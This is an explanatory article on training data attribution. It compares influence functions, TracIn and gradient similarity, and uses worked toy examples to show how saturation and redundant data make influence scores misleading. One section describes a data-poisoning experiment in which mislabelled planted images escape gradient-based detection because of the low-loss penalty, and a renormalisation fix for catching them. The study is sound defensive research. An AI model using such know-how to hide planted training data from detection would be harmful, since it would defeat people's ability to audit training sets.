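# Why highly influential training examples may have little effect on a trained model: saturation and feature redundancy

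## What does it mean to call a training example influential?

Training data attribution studies which training examples contribute to a given behaviour of a machine learning model. A researcher picks a query, meaning an input and the output of interest, and an attribution method gives each training example an influence score, which estimates how much the example affected the model on that query. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, choose data for further training, and explain why a model gave a particular answer. However, researchers can delete a top-scoring example, retrain, and end up with nearly the same model. This can happen even when the scores are calculated correctly, because the model had little left to learn about the query (saturation) or because other data would have taught it the same thing (redundancy).

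### Loss, gradients and the shape of the valley

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct text, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero.

The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly moving all the parameters a small step against the gradient, using one example or a small batch each time. The learning rate sets the size of the step. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

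The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. If the loss is shaped like a valley, the Hessian is large in the direction across the valley and small along its flat floor, where the parameters can move a long way with little change in the loss.

### The removal effect

The most direct way to find out what an example did is to train without it. Write $L(q,\theta)$ for the loss on query $q$ at parameters $\theta$, $\hat\theta$ for the parameters after training on everything, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training on everything except example $z$. The removal effect, also called the leave-one-out effect, is

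$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\hat\theta).$$

A positive value means the query loss goes up when the example is missing, so the example was helping. The group removal effect is the same difference for a set of examples removed together.

The definition needs no theory of how the model works and applies to any kind of model, but scoring $n$ examples this way takes $n+1$ training runs. Even that is not enough to score them reliably, because two runs on identical data usually give somewhat different models, and a single retraining cannot separate the effect of the deletion from this random variation. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), reports that measuring one example's effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, so halving the noise takes four times the training. The survey also describes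 a method that takes less computation, in which Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models on random subsets of the data and compared the models trained with an example to those trained without it. This still took 4,000 models for the 50,000 small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

### The influence function

The influence function estimates the removal effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a few odd data points can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data. Cook, Weisberg and others developed related diagnostics to find which cases a fitted regression line depended on, though Cook (1986) thought the influence curve might be more hindrance than help for that purpose. These problems were small, in one case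 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to modern machine learning by showing how to compute it without writing out the Hessian.

The derivation takes three steps. Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ examples.

1. Give example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training now minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. Choosing $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels the example's own share of the average, which is the same as removing it.
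2. Find how far the optimum moves. At the new optimum the total gradient is zero. The gradient of $R$ was zero at the old optimum, so after a small shift $\Delta$ it is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$. That gives $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, and hence $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
3. Carry the shift over to the query. For a small $\Delta$ the query loss changes by about $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$.

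Putting in $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the estimate of the removal effect:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Papers define influence with different signs, which often causes confusion, but the content is the same. In the form above, also used by Hammoudeh and Lowd, a positive score marks a helpful example, matching the sign of the removal effect. Koh and Liang instead define influence as the derivative for *adding* weight, which has the opposite sign and lacks the factor $1/n$. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) keeps that version, so a positive score there marks a harmful example.

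Koh and Liang interpret the influence formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier. An example that the model still fits poorly has a large gradient, so it tends to get a large score. The inverse Hessian accounts for what they call the "resistance" of the other training points. If an example moves the parameters in a direction that barely changes the loss on those points, there is little resistance and its influence is large.

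One of their demonstrations shows how users hope to trace a model's errors to its training data with influence scores. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which ones would return to hospital, after discarding most of the children who had not returned. Three of the four children left in the training set had been readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these test children, the four training children had the highest influence scores, each 30 to 40 times as high as that of the next most influential example.

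The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. This holds for logistic regression, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual removal effects matched closely when they used it on a handwritten-digit task. The estimate can be inaccurate for large neural networks, which don't meet the assumption. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) still applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that a newer method, LoRIF, has extended gradient-based attribution to 70 billion parameters.

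### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the training run that actually took place. Suppose each step uses a single example. Their method, TracIn, watches the query loss and credits every fall (or rise) to the example in use at that step. In its ideal form the score of example $z$ is

$$\sum_{t\,:\,z_t=z}\big[L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\big],$$

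where the sum runs over the steps that used $z$. Examples with a positive total are proponents and those with a negative total are opponents. The books balance exactly: add up the scores of all the training examples and the result is the total fall in query loss from the start of training to the end.

Nobody can run the ideal form at scale. It requires knowing the query before training starts, and real training uses many examples per step. So Pruthi and colleagues approximate. A gradient step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ changes the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, and the query loss therefore falls by roughly $\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_t)$. On a digit-recognition network this approximation tracked the true change per step with a correlation of 0.978. The checkpoint form then evaluates the product only at $k$ saved checkpoints:

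$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i}).$$

Moving to the checkpoint form changes what the score means, because this form scores every example at every checkpoint, whether or not training used the example around then. As Pruthi and colleagues note, it can even score an example that was never in the training set. The score is therefore closer to an estimate of how a step on the example would have affected the query at those checkpoints than to a record of what happened during training.

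### Gradient similarity

The gradient dot product in that last formula also serves as a score by itself. It multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A high score can therefore come from a long training gradient or from good alignment with the query, as *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) points out.

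*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) found that dot-product scores kept selecting training examples with extremely large gradients. The remedy was to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine between −1 and 1. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a version of TracIn that applies the same correction at each checkpoint. But the correction ignores a real effect of length, since longer gradients move the parameters further.

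Two examples can have similar gradients because they share a format, even if their content has little in common. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false or a choice among four letters, and compared the gradients in eight language models. Different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine near 0.4, after a correction for noise, while the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a cosine near zero. They also found that LESS, a method that chooses fine-tuning data by gradient cosine, had selected letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool for a multiple-choice target. They grant that data in a matching format often does raise benchmark scores. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the more general point that TracIn uses gradient similarity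 as a proxy for influence, an assumption that may not always hold.

### The same pair of examples, scored each way

A model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows how far these quantities can differ. Let the loss on a data point $x$ be $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, and let the training data be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Training sets $\theta$ to the average of the data, which is 4. The query is 5, and the training example we consider is 10.

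| Quantity | Value for the example 10 |
|---|---|
| Removal effect | 2.625 |
| Influence function estimate | 1.2 |
| Ideal TracIn, 10 used last | 2.625 |
| Ideal TracIn, 10 used second, after 4 | −1.5 |
| Gradient dot product at $\theta=4$ | 6 |
| Gradient cosine at $\theta=4$ | 1 |

Removing the 10 lowers the average to 2.5 and raises the query loss from 0.5 to 3.125. The influence function substantially underestimates this increase because it is accurate only for small changes in weight, and the 10 is a fifth of the data. The gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

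The TracIn rows assume one pass through the data with learning rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so $\theta$ is the running average of the examples and ends at exactly 4 whatever their order. When the 10 is used last, it moves $\theta$ from 2.5 to 4, towards the query. When it is used straight after the 4, it moves $\theta$ from 4 to 7, past the query, and later examples bring it back. The same example is therefore a proponent in one run and an opponent in the other, even though both runs use the same dataset and end in identical models. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this effect also occurs at full scale, where ideal TracIn can give two identical copies of an example scores that differ by orders of magnitude simply because training used them at different times.

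These numbers are all valid, but they don't all measure the same thing. The removal effect measures what would change without the example, and the influence function estimates that effect. Ideal TracIn measures how the query loss changed when training used the example. The cosine measures how similar a training example's gradient is to the query's. The checkpoint form of TracIn falls somewhere between ideal TracIn and the cosine.

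### Additivity

Users usually want to know about a group of examples, such as a source, a topic or the top hundred results, and the usual shortcut is to add up the individual scores. This assumes additivity, which means that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influence scores. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) notes that most attribution methods are assumed to have this property. For the influence function, it follows from the derivation, because parameter shifts add to first order. Ideal TracIn scores also add up exactly, but their sum is the fall in loss over a run that used all the data, which doesn't necessarily predict what would happen in a run that used less.

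The field's standard test, the linear datamodeling score, also relies on this assumption. It retrains the model on many subsets of the data, predicts each outcome by summing the scores of the examples in the subset, and checks whether the predictions rank the outcomes correctly.

The assumption that individual influences add up is often decent for ranking groups of examples but poor for estimating the size of their effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise experiments in which summed influence scores ranked groups of related examples well but tended to underestimate the effect of removing them. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that the average effect of deleting a group equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual term, so the accuracy of the sum depends on the size of the residual.

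The error from adding up individual influences to estimate a group's influence can be large. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data arranged in two pairs, where the model succeeds only if it has at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, every group gets the same credit, 1/4. The credit for any two groups is therefore 1/2, even though the model fails with two groups from the same pair and succeeds with one from each. No assignment of individual credit that respects the symmetry can distinguish these cases. For a similar reason, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) doesn't assume that influences add up, and includes a term for how the examples in a group interact.

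### Reading a score as a cause

Removing a training example with a high influence score may not change what the model does, although common descriptions of influence can suggest that it would. Koh and Liang present influence functions as a way to find the training points "responsible" for a prediction. Grosse and colleagues want to know which examples "most contribute to a given behavior", and *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the field's aim as identifying the data that "drive specific behaviors". Readers can easily take such phrases to mean that the model does something because of one high-scoring example. Pruthi and colleagues mention the simplest case in which removal makes little difference: when a dataset contains several copies of an example, deleting one will probably have no effect, even though the copies together are influential. Training still uses each copy, and each can have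 a high score.

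## How can one example score high and yet change almost nothing?

The effect of duplicate examples can be worked out exactly for a model with one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0. Ten identical training examples and the query all have the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, so $\theta=1$ is ideal for all of them. Training takes one gradient step on each copy, with a learning rate of 0.5.

The gradient is $\theta-1$, so each step moves $\theta$ half of the remaining way to 1. It goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Halving the distance divides the squared error by four, so after $t$ steps the query loss is $0.5\times4^{-t}$. It starts at 0.5 and ends at about 0.0000005 after ten steps.

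### Five answers for the first copy

How much did the first copy matter? Here are five reasonable ways to answer, all for the same copy in the same run.

| Measure | Value for the first copy |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate at the start | 0.5 |
| Observed fall in loss at its step | 0.375 |
| Equal (Shapley) share | 0.05 |
| Removal effect | 0.0000014 |
| Gradient product at the end | 0.000001 |

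The first-order estimate is the learning rate times the product of the two gradients, $0.5\times(-1)\times(-1)=0.5$, which equals the entire initial loss. This is too high because it assumes the slope at $\theta=0$ stays constant, while the loss curve flattens as the loss falls. The first step actually reduced the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. This reduction of 0.375 is the copy's ideal TracIn score, and it is 75% of the total reduction in the query's loss during training.

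Retraining without the first copy leaves nine steps and a final loss of $0.5\times4^{-9}$, or about 0.0000019, which is only 0.0000014 more than before. This is consistent with the 75% because, with the first copy gone, the second copy is used at $\theta=0$ and lowers the loss by the same 0.375. Each later copy likewise takes the place of the one before it, so the new run lacks only a tenth step. The removal effect of the first copy therefore equals the fall in loss that the tenth copy produced in the original run, which is $4^9=262{,}144$ times smaller than the fall the first copy produced. If the researcher keeps the run at ten steps by using one of the remaining copies twice, the removal effect is zero.

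The Shapley share comes from game theory. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies it to training data by averaging what an example adds to every possible subset of the others. Identical copies must get equal shares, so each gets a tenth of the total fall. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) gives a different result because it divides the credit for each training step among the examples in that step's batch. Here every batch has one member, so the first copy gets the whole 0.375.

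The gradient product at the end is tiny because training has almost finished: both gradients are $-1/1024$. It lands near the removal effect partly by luck, since it takes no account of the learning rate or of when training used the copy. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use a formula that does take account of both. It starts with the copy's gradient at its own step, multiplies by the learning rate, shrinks the result by a factor for each later step, and finally multiplies by the query's gradient at the end of training. For the first copy the nine later steps each halve its effect, giving

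$$0.5\times\frac{1}{2^9}\times\frac{1}{1024}\approx0.00000095,$$

against an exact value of 0.00000143. The formula gives all ten copies the same number. An early copy has a larger gradient, but more later steps then shrink its effect, and here the two cancel exactly. Wang and colleagues describe the same thing in a language model: an early text about quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many similar texts follow it.

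The large and small answers differ mostly in how many other copies are present when a copy's value is measured. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) treats the value of a training point as a function of which other points are already there, and that fits this example well. The observed fall of 0.375 is the value of a copy when no others have come before it. The removal effect is its value when the other nine are present. The Shapley share averages its value over all the cases in between.

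### Adding up the scores

The ten observed falls are 0.375, 0.094, 0.023 and so on, and they add up to just under 0.5. The ten Shapley shares add up to the same total. The ten removal effects add up to only 0.000014, although removing all ten copies together would undo the entire fall.

The first-order estimates computed at the start go wrong in the other direction. They give each of the ten copies 0.5, for a total of 5, when only 0.5 of loss existed, because each copy gets credit for removing the same loss. The checkpoint form of TracIn would give these scores if the starting parameters were the only checkpoint. With the final parameters as the only checkpoint, each copy would get about 0.0000005, for a total of about 0.000005. So the choice of checkpoint changes every score by a factor of about a million without changing the ranking of the copies.

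Evaluating each first-order estimate at its own step lowers the total to 0.667, which is still a third too high because a learning rate of 0.5 is large for a straight-line approximation. Smaller steps would reduce this remaining error, but if there were enough of them to bring the loss just as low, the estimate at the starting checkpoint would still overcount.

Each of the ten copies multiplies the loss by a quarter, so in multiplicative terms they all have the same effect. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Simfluence*. It gives every training example two numbers, one for how much the example multiplies the query loss and one for how much it adds or subtracts, and learns both from earlier training runs. They used it to predict the final losses of new fine-tuning runs on three language tasks. The version with both numbers ranked those losses better than the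 version with only the additive one in all seven combinations of task, model and fine-tuning method tested. In one set-up on a textual entailment task, the rank correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.89. This is decent evidence that diminishing returns matter in real fine-tuning, although the experiment doesn't isolate duplicate examples as the reason.

### The influence function on the same ten copies

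In the example so far, the optimum that the influence function assumes is $\theta=1$, where every gradient is zero, so every copy would score exactly zero. To get something more informative, add a ridge penalty, a standard term that pulls parameters towards zero. Training now minimises

$$\tfrac12\theta^2+10\times\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2.$$

The optimum is $\theta=10/11$, where the penalty's pull towards 0 balances the copies' pull towards 1. The query loss there is $\tfrac12(1/11)^2$, or about 0.0041. The gradient of the query and of each copy is $-1/11$. The second derivative of the whole objective is 11, of which 1 comes from the penalty and 10 from the copies. The influence function therefore predicts that removing one copy will raise the query loss by

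$$\frac{1}{11}\times\frac{1}{11}\times\frac{1}{11}=\frac{1}{1331}\approx0.00075.$$

The estimate already includes the usual formula's factor of $1/n$ because the objective is a sum instead of an average. Retraining on nine copies gives $\theta=9/10$ and a true rise of 0.00087, so the estimate is about 13% too low, which is quite good for an example that makes up a tenth of the data.

It gets much worse for groups:

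| Copies removed | Sum of influence scores | True rise in query loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00075 | 0.00087 |
| 5 | 0.0038 | 0.0098 |
| 9 | 0.0068 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.0075 | 0.496 |

For all ten copies the sum is too small by a factor of 66. Two separate errors multiply to give this.

1. The parameter moves further than predicted. Most of what Koh and Liang call "resistance" comes from the copies themselves here. The influence function keeps it fixed at 11, but removing $k$ copies lowers it to $11-k$. The true shift in $\theta$ is therefore $1/(1-k/11)$ times the predicted one, which is 1.1 times for one copy and 11 times for all ten.
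2. The query loss curves upwards. Even with the correct shift, from $10/11$ all the way to 0, following the initial slope would give a rise of only 0.083, a sixth of the true one.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) analyses the first error for classifiers. When the removed points are identical, a more accurate approximation that updates the Hessian differs from the influence function by a factor of the same form. The factor is large when few of the remaining points lie in the direction of the removed ones. The paper's upper limit on this factor depends on the strength of the penalty. With the numbers used here the limit is 11, so removing all ten copies is the worst case.

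The toy example is a harder case for summed influence scores than most real data. Koh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of training points, each containing up to a quarter of the data, and retrained without each group. They chose many of the groups to contain similar points that should act together. The summed scores were mostly too low, as in the toy example, but their rank correlation with the true effects was 0.89 to 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial cases where the ranking fails, and they could not fully explain why it was so much more accurate on real datasets.

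The method in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* partly corrects this by accounting for the curvature of the query loss, but it keeps the influence function's estimate of how far the parameters move. For the ten copies, this raises the prediction from 0.0075 to 0.0109, still far below 0.496. The method may be better at ranking groups, its main test, than at estimating the size of a very large effect.

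### One unique example against ten copies

Underestimating a group matters more because it doesn't affect all the data equally. We can see this by adding a second, independent parameter $\phi$, with its own ridge penalty and a single training example, whose loss is $\tfrac12(\phi-0.5)^2$. The query loss is then $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12(\phi-0.5)^2$.

The optimum for $\phi$ is 0.25, halfway between the penalty's target and the example's. Both gradients are $-0.25$ at that point and the second derivative is 2, so the unique example gets an influence score of $0.25^2/2$, or about 0.031. Removing the example moves $\phi$ to 0 and raises the query loss by 0.094.

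| | Influence score | True removal effect | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten copies | 0.00075 | 0.00087 | 0.050 |
| The unique example | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| All ten copies together | 0.0075 (sum) | 0.496 | 0.496 (sum) |

The unique example scores some 40 times more than any copy. That order is correct for single removals, where the true ratio is even larger, at 108. But adding up the scores to compare the two lessons in the data makes the unique example seem four times as important as the ten copies together, when the copies are actually five times as important. Guu and colleagues warn that a hundred examples that teach something essential can all rank below one that teaches something minor but unique. They attribute this to influence functions splitting the credit evenly among redundant examples. The ten copies do get equal scores, but those scores add up to only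 1.5% of the group's effect. Shapley shares split the full credit, which is why the last column adds up correctly.

The unique example still has the highest individual Shapley share. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same pattern in a toy classification problem with a small neural network. All but one of the clusters have several points, and removing one point from such a cluster does not move the decision boundary. The remaining cluster is a single point, which is the only one whose removal has an effect and also has the highest Shapley value.

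Ideal TracIn ranks the examples differently. If we return to training step by step without penalties and give the unique example one step of size 0.5 as well, that step lowers the query loss by 0.094. Removing the example raises the loss by the same amount, because no other example can make up for its absence. The first copy lowered the loss by 0.375, so its score is four times as high, yet removing the unique example raises the loss 65,536 times as much as removing the first copy. The second copy has the same score as the unique example, but removing it also has almost no effect.

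The overstatement depends on timing, since the tenth copy's recorded credit equals its removal effect and only the nine earlier copies get more. Averaging over every possible order of the copies still gives each one 0.05, about 35,000 times its removal effect. Pruthi and colleagues would blame the removal test here, which they consider the worse question to ask about data like this. *Integrated Influence* similarly objects that leaving out one example removes only its unique information and keeps what other examples share with it. Both are fair objections to using single removals to measure what the model learned from, but they don't help someone who wants to change the model by deleting data. That person would waste effort by deleting the first copy because of its TracIn score, and could seriously damage the model by deleting all ten because each has a low influence score.

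## What does saturation of the loss do to influence scores?

The ten copies had a squared loss, which flattens gradually, since halving the error halves the slope. Classifiers and language models usually train on negative log probability, which flattens much faster. Gradient-based scores include the slope of the loss as a factor, so an example the model already gets right can score close to zero, however much it contributed earlier.

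Log-odds make this easy to calculate. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer, its log-odds are $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 when the right answer is as likely as all the wrong ones combined. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $-(1-p)$. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an attribution method of the same name, relies on these formulas holding for any number of possible answers.

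| Log-odds | Probability | Loss | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Suppose some training data push the log-odds from 0 to 5. Extrapolating from the slope at 0 gives a drop in loss of $5\times0.5=2.5$, but the loss at 0 is only 0.693, and it actually falls by 0.686. A second push of the same size, from 5 to 10, cuts the loss by about 0.007. An influence score based on the change in loss is therefore about a hundred times larger for the first push than for the second.

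### Three kinds of saturation

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds. The gradient dot product between a training example $z$ and a query $q$ is therefore

$$(1-p_q)\,(1-p_z)\;\nabla m_q\cdot\nabla m_z.$$

The last factor measures how much a parameter change that raises the log-odds of one example also raises the log-odds of the other. The first two factors measure how much the model can still improve on each example. Either can be close to zero, and both depend on the checkpoint.

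**The query is saturated.** If the finished model gives the query log-odds of 10, every training example's score is multiplied by the same factor, 0.000045. The ranking at that checkpoint doesn't change, but the scores understate the effect of deletion. Suppose the log-odds come from two pushes of 5 each. Based on the slope at 10, losing one push should raise the loss by 0.00023, but the true rise is 0.0067, about 29 times as much. Losing both should raise it by 0.00045, but the true rise is 0.693, about 1,500 times as much.

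When a score sums over several checkpoints, a saturated query can also change the ranking, because the late checkpoints add almost nothing to the sum. In their digit-recognition network, Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. They recommend choosing checkpoints where the loss is falling quickly.

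**The training example is saturated.** This distorts the ranking more, because $1-p_z$ differs from one training example to the next. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) shows that the length of an example's gradient limits how much one step on it can reduce the loss on any other example. So a small gradient means that the model has little left to learn from the example at that moment, but it doesn't mean that the model would be the same if it had been trained without that example.

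For instance, suppose a training example and the query share a parameter $\phi$ that no other data affect, $\phi$ is the log-odds of the right answer on both, and there is a weak ridge penalty of $0.0005\,\phi^2$. Training settles at $\phi\approx5.25$, where the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.5%. The influence function predicts that removing the example will raise the query loss by 0.0044. Removing it and retraining actually returns $\phi$ to 0 and raises the loss by 0.688, 155 times the predicted amount. There is no redundancy here, because the example is the only reason the model gets the query right. Its score is low because the model has fitted it so well.

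Some of that error arises because the query is also saturated. Measuring the query in log-odds removes that part, but the influence function still predicts a drop of 0.84 when the true drop is 5.25. For logistic regression, statisticians correct this by dividing the estimate by one minus the share of the curvature that the training example itself supplies. That share is 84% here, and dividing 0.84 by 0.16 gives the true drop of 5.25. *TRAK* starts from the corrected formula but leaves out the division. Leaving it out made little difference in its experiments, which is plausible for large datasets, where one example rarely supplies most of the curvature in any direction.

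Researchers who study which parts of an input matter to a network ran into the same problem earlier. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gradually brightened images from black and recorded the output of Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the output had already flattened at a fifth of full brightness, so the gradient at the real image gave little information about which pixels mattered. The paper hypothesized that gradients for important features become small only after the network has learned those features.

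A score from an early checkpoint usually errs the other way, overstating the effect of removing an example. At log-odds 0, the first push of 5 scores 2.5. If the second push follows later in training, removing the first raises the finished model's loss by only 0.0067, so the early score overstates the removal effect by a factor of about 370. The ten copies had the same problem.

Wang and colleagues estimated the influence of each training batch on the final version of a language model with 410 million parameters, adjusting for the learning rate. Batches from a brief warm-up at the start had very high influence. Influence then dropped sharply for the next batches and rose gradually towards the end of training. The researchers attribute the low middle period to later data, since an example's influence fell most when similar examples followed it. Warm-up batches are an exception because gradients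 are very large during the warm-up and shrink quickly afterwards. Later training never fully removes the effect of these batches, so an early score does not always overstate influence.

These influences are estimates, but a training experiment by Wang and colleagues gives them some support. Selecting well-aligned batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave nearly the same performance as selecting them throughout training.

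They also used a text about a military video game as the query for a small language model whose training data contained the same text. After one pass through the data, a text about war history ranked above the identical copy, because the copy had appeared in the low-influence period. The copy ranked first after the second and third passes.

### Loss, probability or log-odds

Whether saturation shows up depends partly on what the researcher measures. Suppose four groups of training examples each contribute 2.5 to a query's log-odds, and we remove them one after another.

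| Groups removed | Log-odds | Probability | Loss | Rise in loss at this removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.9994 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0062 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.614 |

Each of the four removals changes the log-odds by the same amount, but the fourth changes the loss about 1,200 times as much as the first, even though the groups are interchangeable and the order of removal is arbitrary. An additive score, which gives each group one number, can describe the log-odds column perfectly but can't describe the loss column well.

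*TRAK* measures log-odds for this reason, and reports that approximating the loss directly works badly because the loss is such a curved function of the log-odds. *Datamodels* (2022) similarly uses the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus that of its strongest competitor. It fits a linear model that predicts an image classifier's margin from the list of images in its training set. In its retraining experiments, the margin on individual test images fell steadily as the researchers removed more of the highest-weighted training images.

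Loss and probability both flatten when the right answer is nearly certain, but only probability flattens when it is very unlikely. Raising the log-odds from −10 to −5 cuts the loss by about 5 but raises the probability by less than 0.007. A training example that makes a rare output much less rare can therefore look important if measured by loss and irrelevant if measured by probability.

Whether to use probability or log-odds depends on the question. Probability is likely better for predicting whether users will notice a deletion. Log-odds are better for measuring how much support an answer has left, because they show a loss of support long before the answer changes.

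Log-odds don't remove every form of saturation, though. The table assumes that every group gives an equal push, but in real training the size of each step depends on the slope of the loss. If a single parameter equals the log-odds and the learning rate is 10, the first step from 0 moves it by 5, and a second step on an identical example moves it by only 0.067. Removing one of the two examples then lowers the log-odds from 5.07 to 5, which is hardly noticeable in any of the three measures. Log-odds can reveal support beyond what the answer needs, but not support that training never added because the loss was already low.

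### The low-loss penalty

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) studied saturated training examples to catch attackers who plant malicious data. A planted example must be influential for the attack to work, but models often fit such examples very closely, and gradient-based methods then give them low scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

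Their theorem covers models with a single output. It applies when the loss is a twice-differentiable, strictly convex function of that output and either always decreases, as logistic loss does in the log-odds, or is symmetric around zero, like squared error. Of any two examples, the one with the lower loss then has the slope closer to zero. This is because strict convexity makes the slope increase as the output increases. If the loss always decreases, a lower loss means a larger output, where the slope is still negative but closer to zero. If the loss is symmetric, a lower loss means an output closer to the minimum, where the slope is zero.

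The theorem concerns the slope with respect to the model's output, but influence scores use gradients with respect to the parameters, which also depend on how strongly the parameters affect the output. The ordering also sometimes fails when there is more than one output. Showing that the penalty matters in a real network therefore took an experiment.

Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes. The training data were 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 150 handwritten zeros from the MNIST digit dataset, with the zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros misclassified MNIST test images 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding the zeros made the networks classify every test zero as an airplane, so the 150 zeros were decisive as a group.

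The influence scores mostly failed to show this. When the query was a test zero, none of the standard methods consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential examples. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, which is particularly odd because the network predicted "airplane". The training zeros typically had losses several orders of magnitude lower than the photographs did, and their gradients were correspondingly small.

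Methods that used the whole training run did up to ten times better than those that used only the final parameters, because they included moments when the zeros still had a high loss. The checkpoint form of TracIn also did better than the version that credits each example only at the steps that trained on it. The median loss of the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third pass through the data, so the credit a zero received depended heavily on when the model trained on it during that pass.

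The low scores may still have been accurate estimates of the effect of removing a single example. Deleting any one zero would probably have changed very little, because the other 149 would have remained. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the problem as a group effect, in which closely related examples reduce each other's losses. The ranking still failed, because it hid the kind of data that determined the model's answer.

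### Giving every gradient the same length

Their solution, renormalisation, divides gradients by their lengths, which turns a gradient dot product into a cosine. This removes the low-loss penalty because the factor $1-p$ changes only a gradient's length, not its direction. They renormalise the checkpoint form of TracIn and call the result GAS (gradient aggregated similarity).

| Score | Query's factor $1-p_q$ | Training example's factor $1-p_z$ |
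|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | kept | kept |
| TRAK | removed | kept |
| Gradient cosine and GAS | removed | removed |

In the experiment with the zeros, Hammoudeh and Lowd measured each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is large when the zeros rank ahead of the photographs. Renormalising raised this area by up to 25 times. GAS did best, but with every method the top five examples were now consistently zeros.

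However, a normalised score no longer measures the size of an effect. In the example with two pushes, if the training examples have the same log-odds gradient as the query, the cosine is 1 both for the push that cut the loss by 0.686 and for the push that cut it by 0.007. A cosine can show that an example pushes the model in the right direction, but not whether that push could still reduce the loss much.

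Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested removal on ordinary photographs. They deleted the highest-ranked training examples for a test image, retrained 20 networks, and counted how many misclassified the image. Deletions based on the renormalised rankings caused at least as many errors as those based on the original rankings at every deletion size. To make the effects measurable, they had picked test images that networks already got wrong 10 to 20% of the time. The loss on those images was far from saturated, and the same deletions would presumably have changed fewer answers on images that every network classified confidently.

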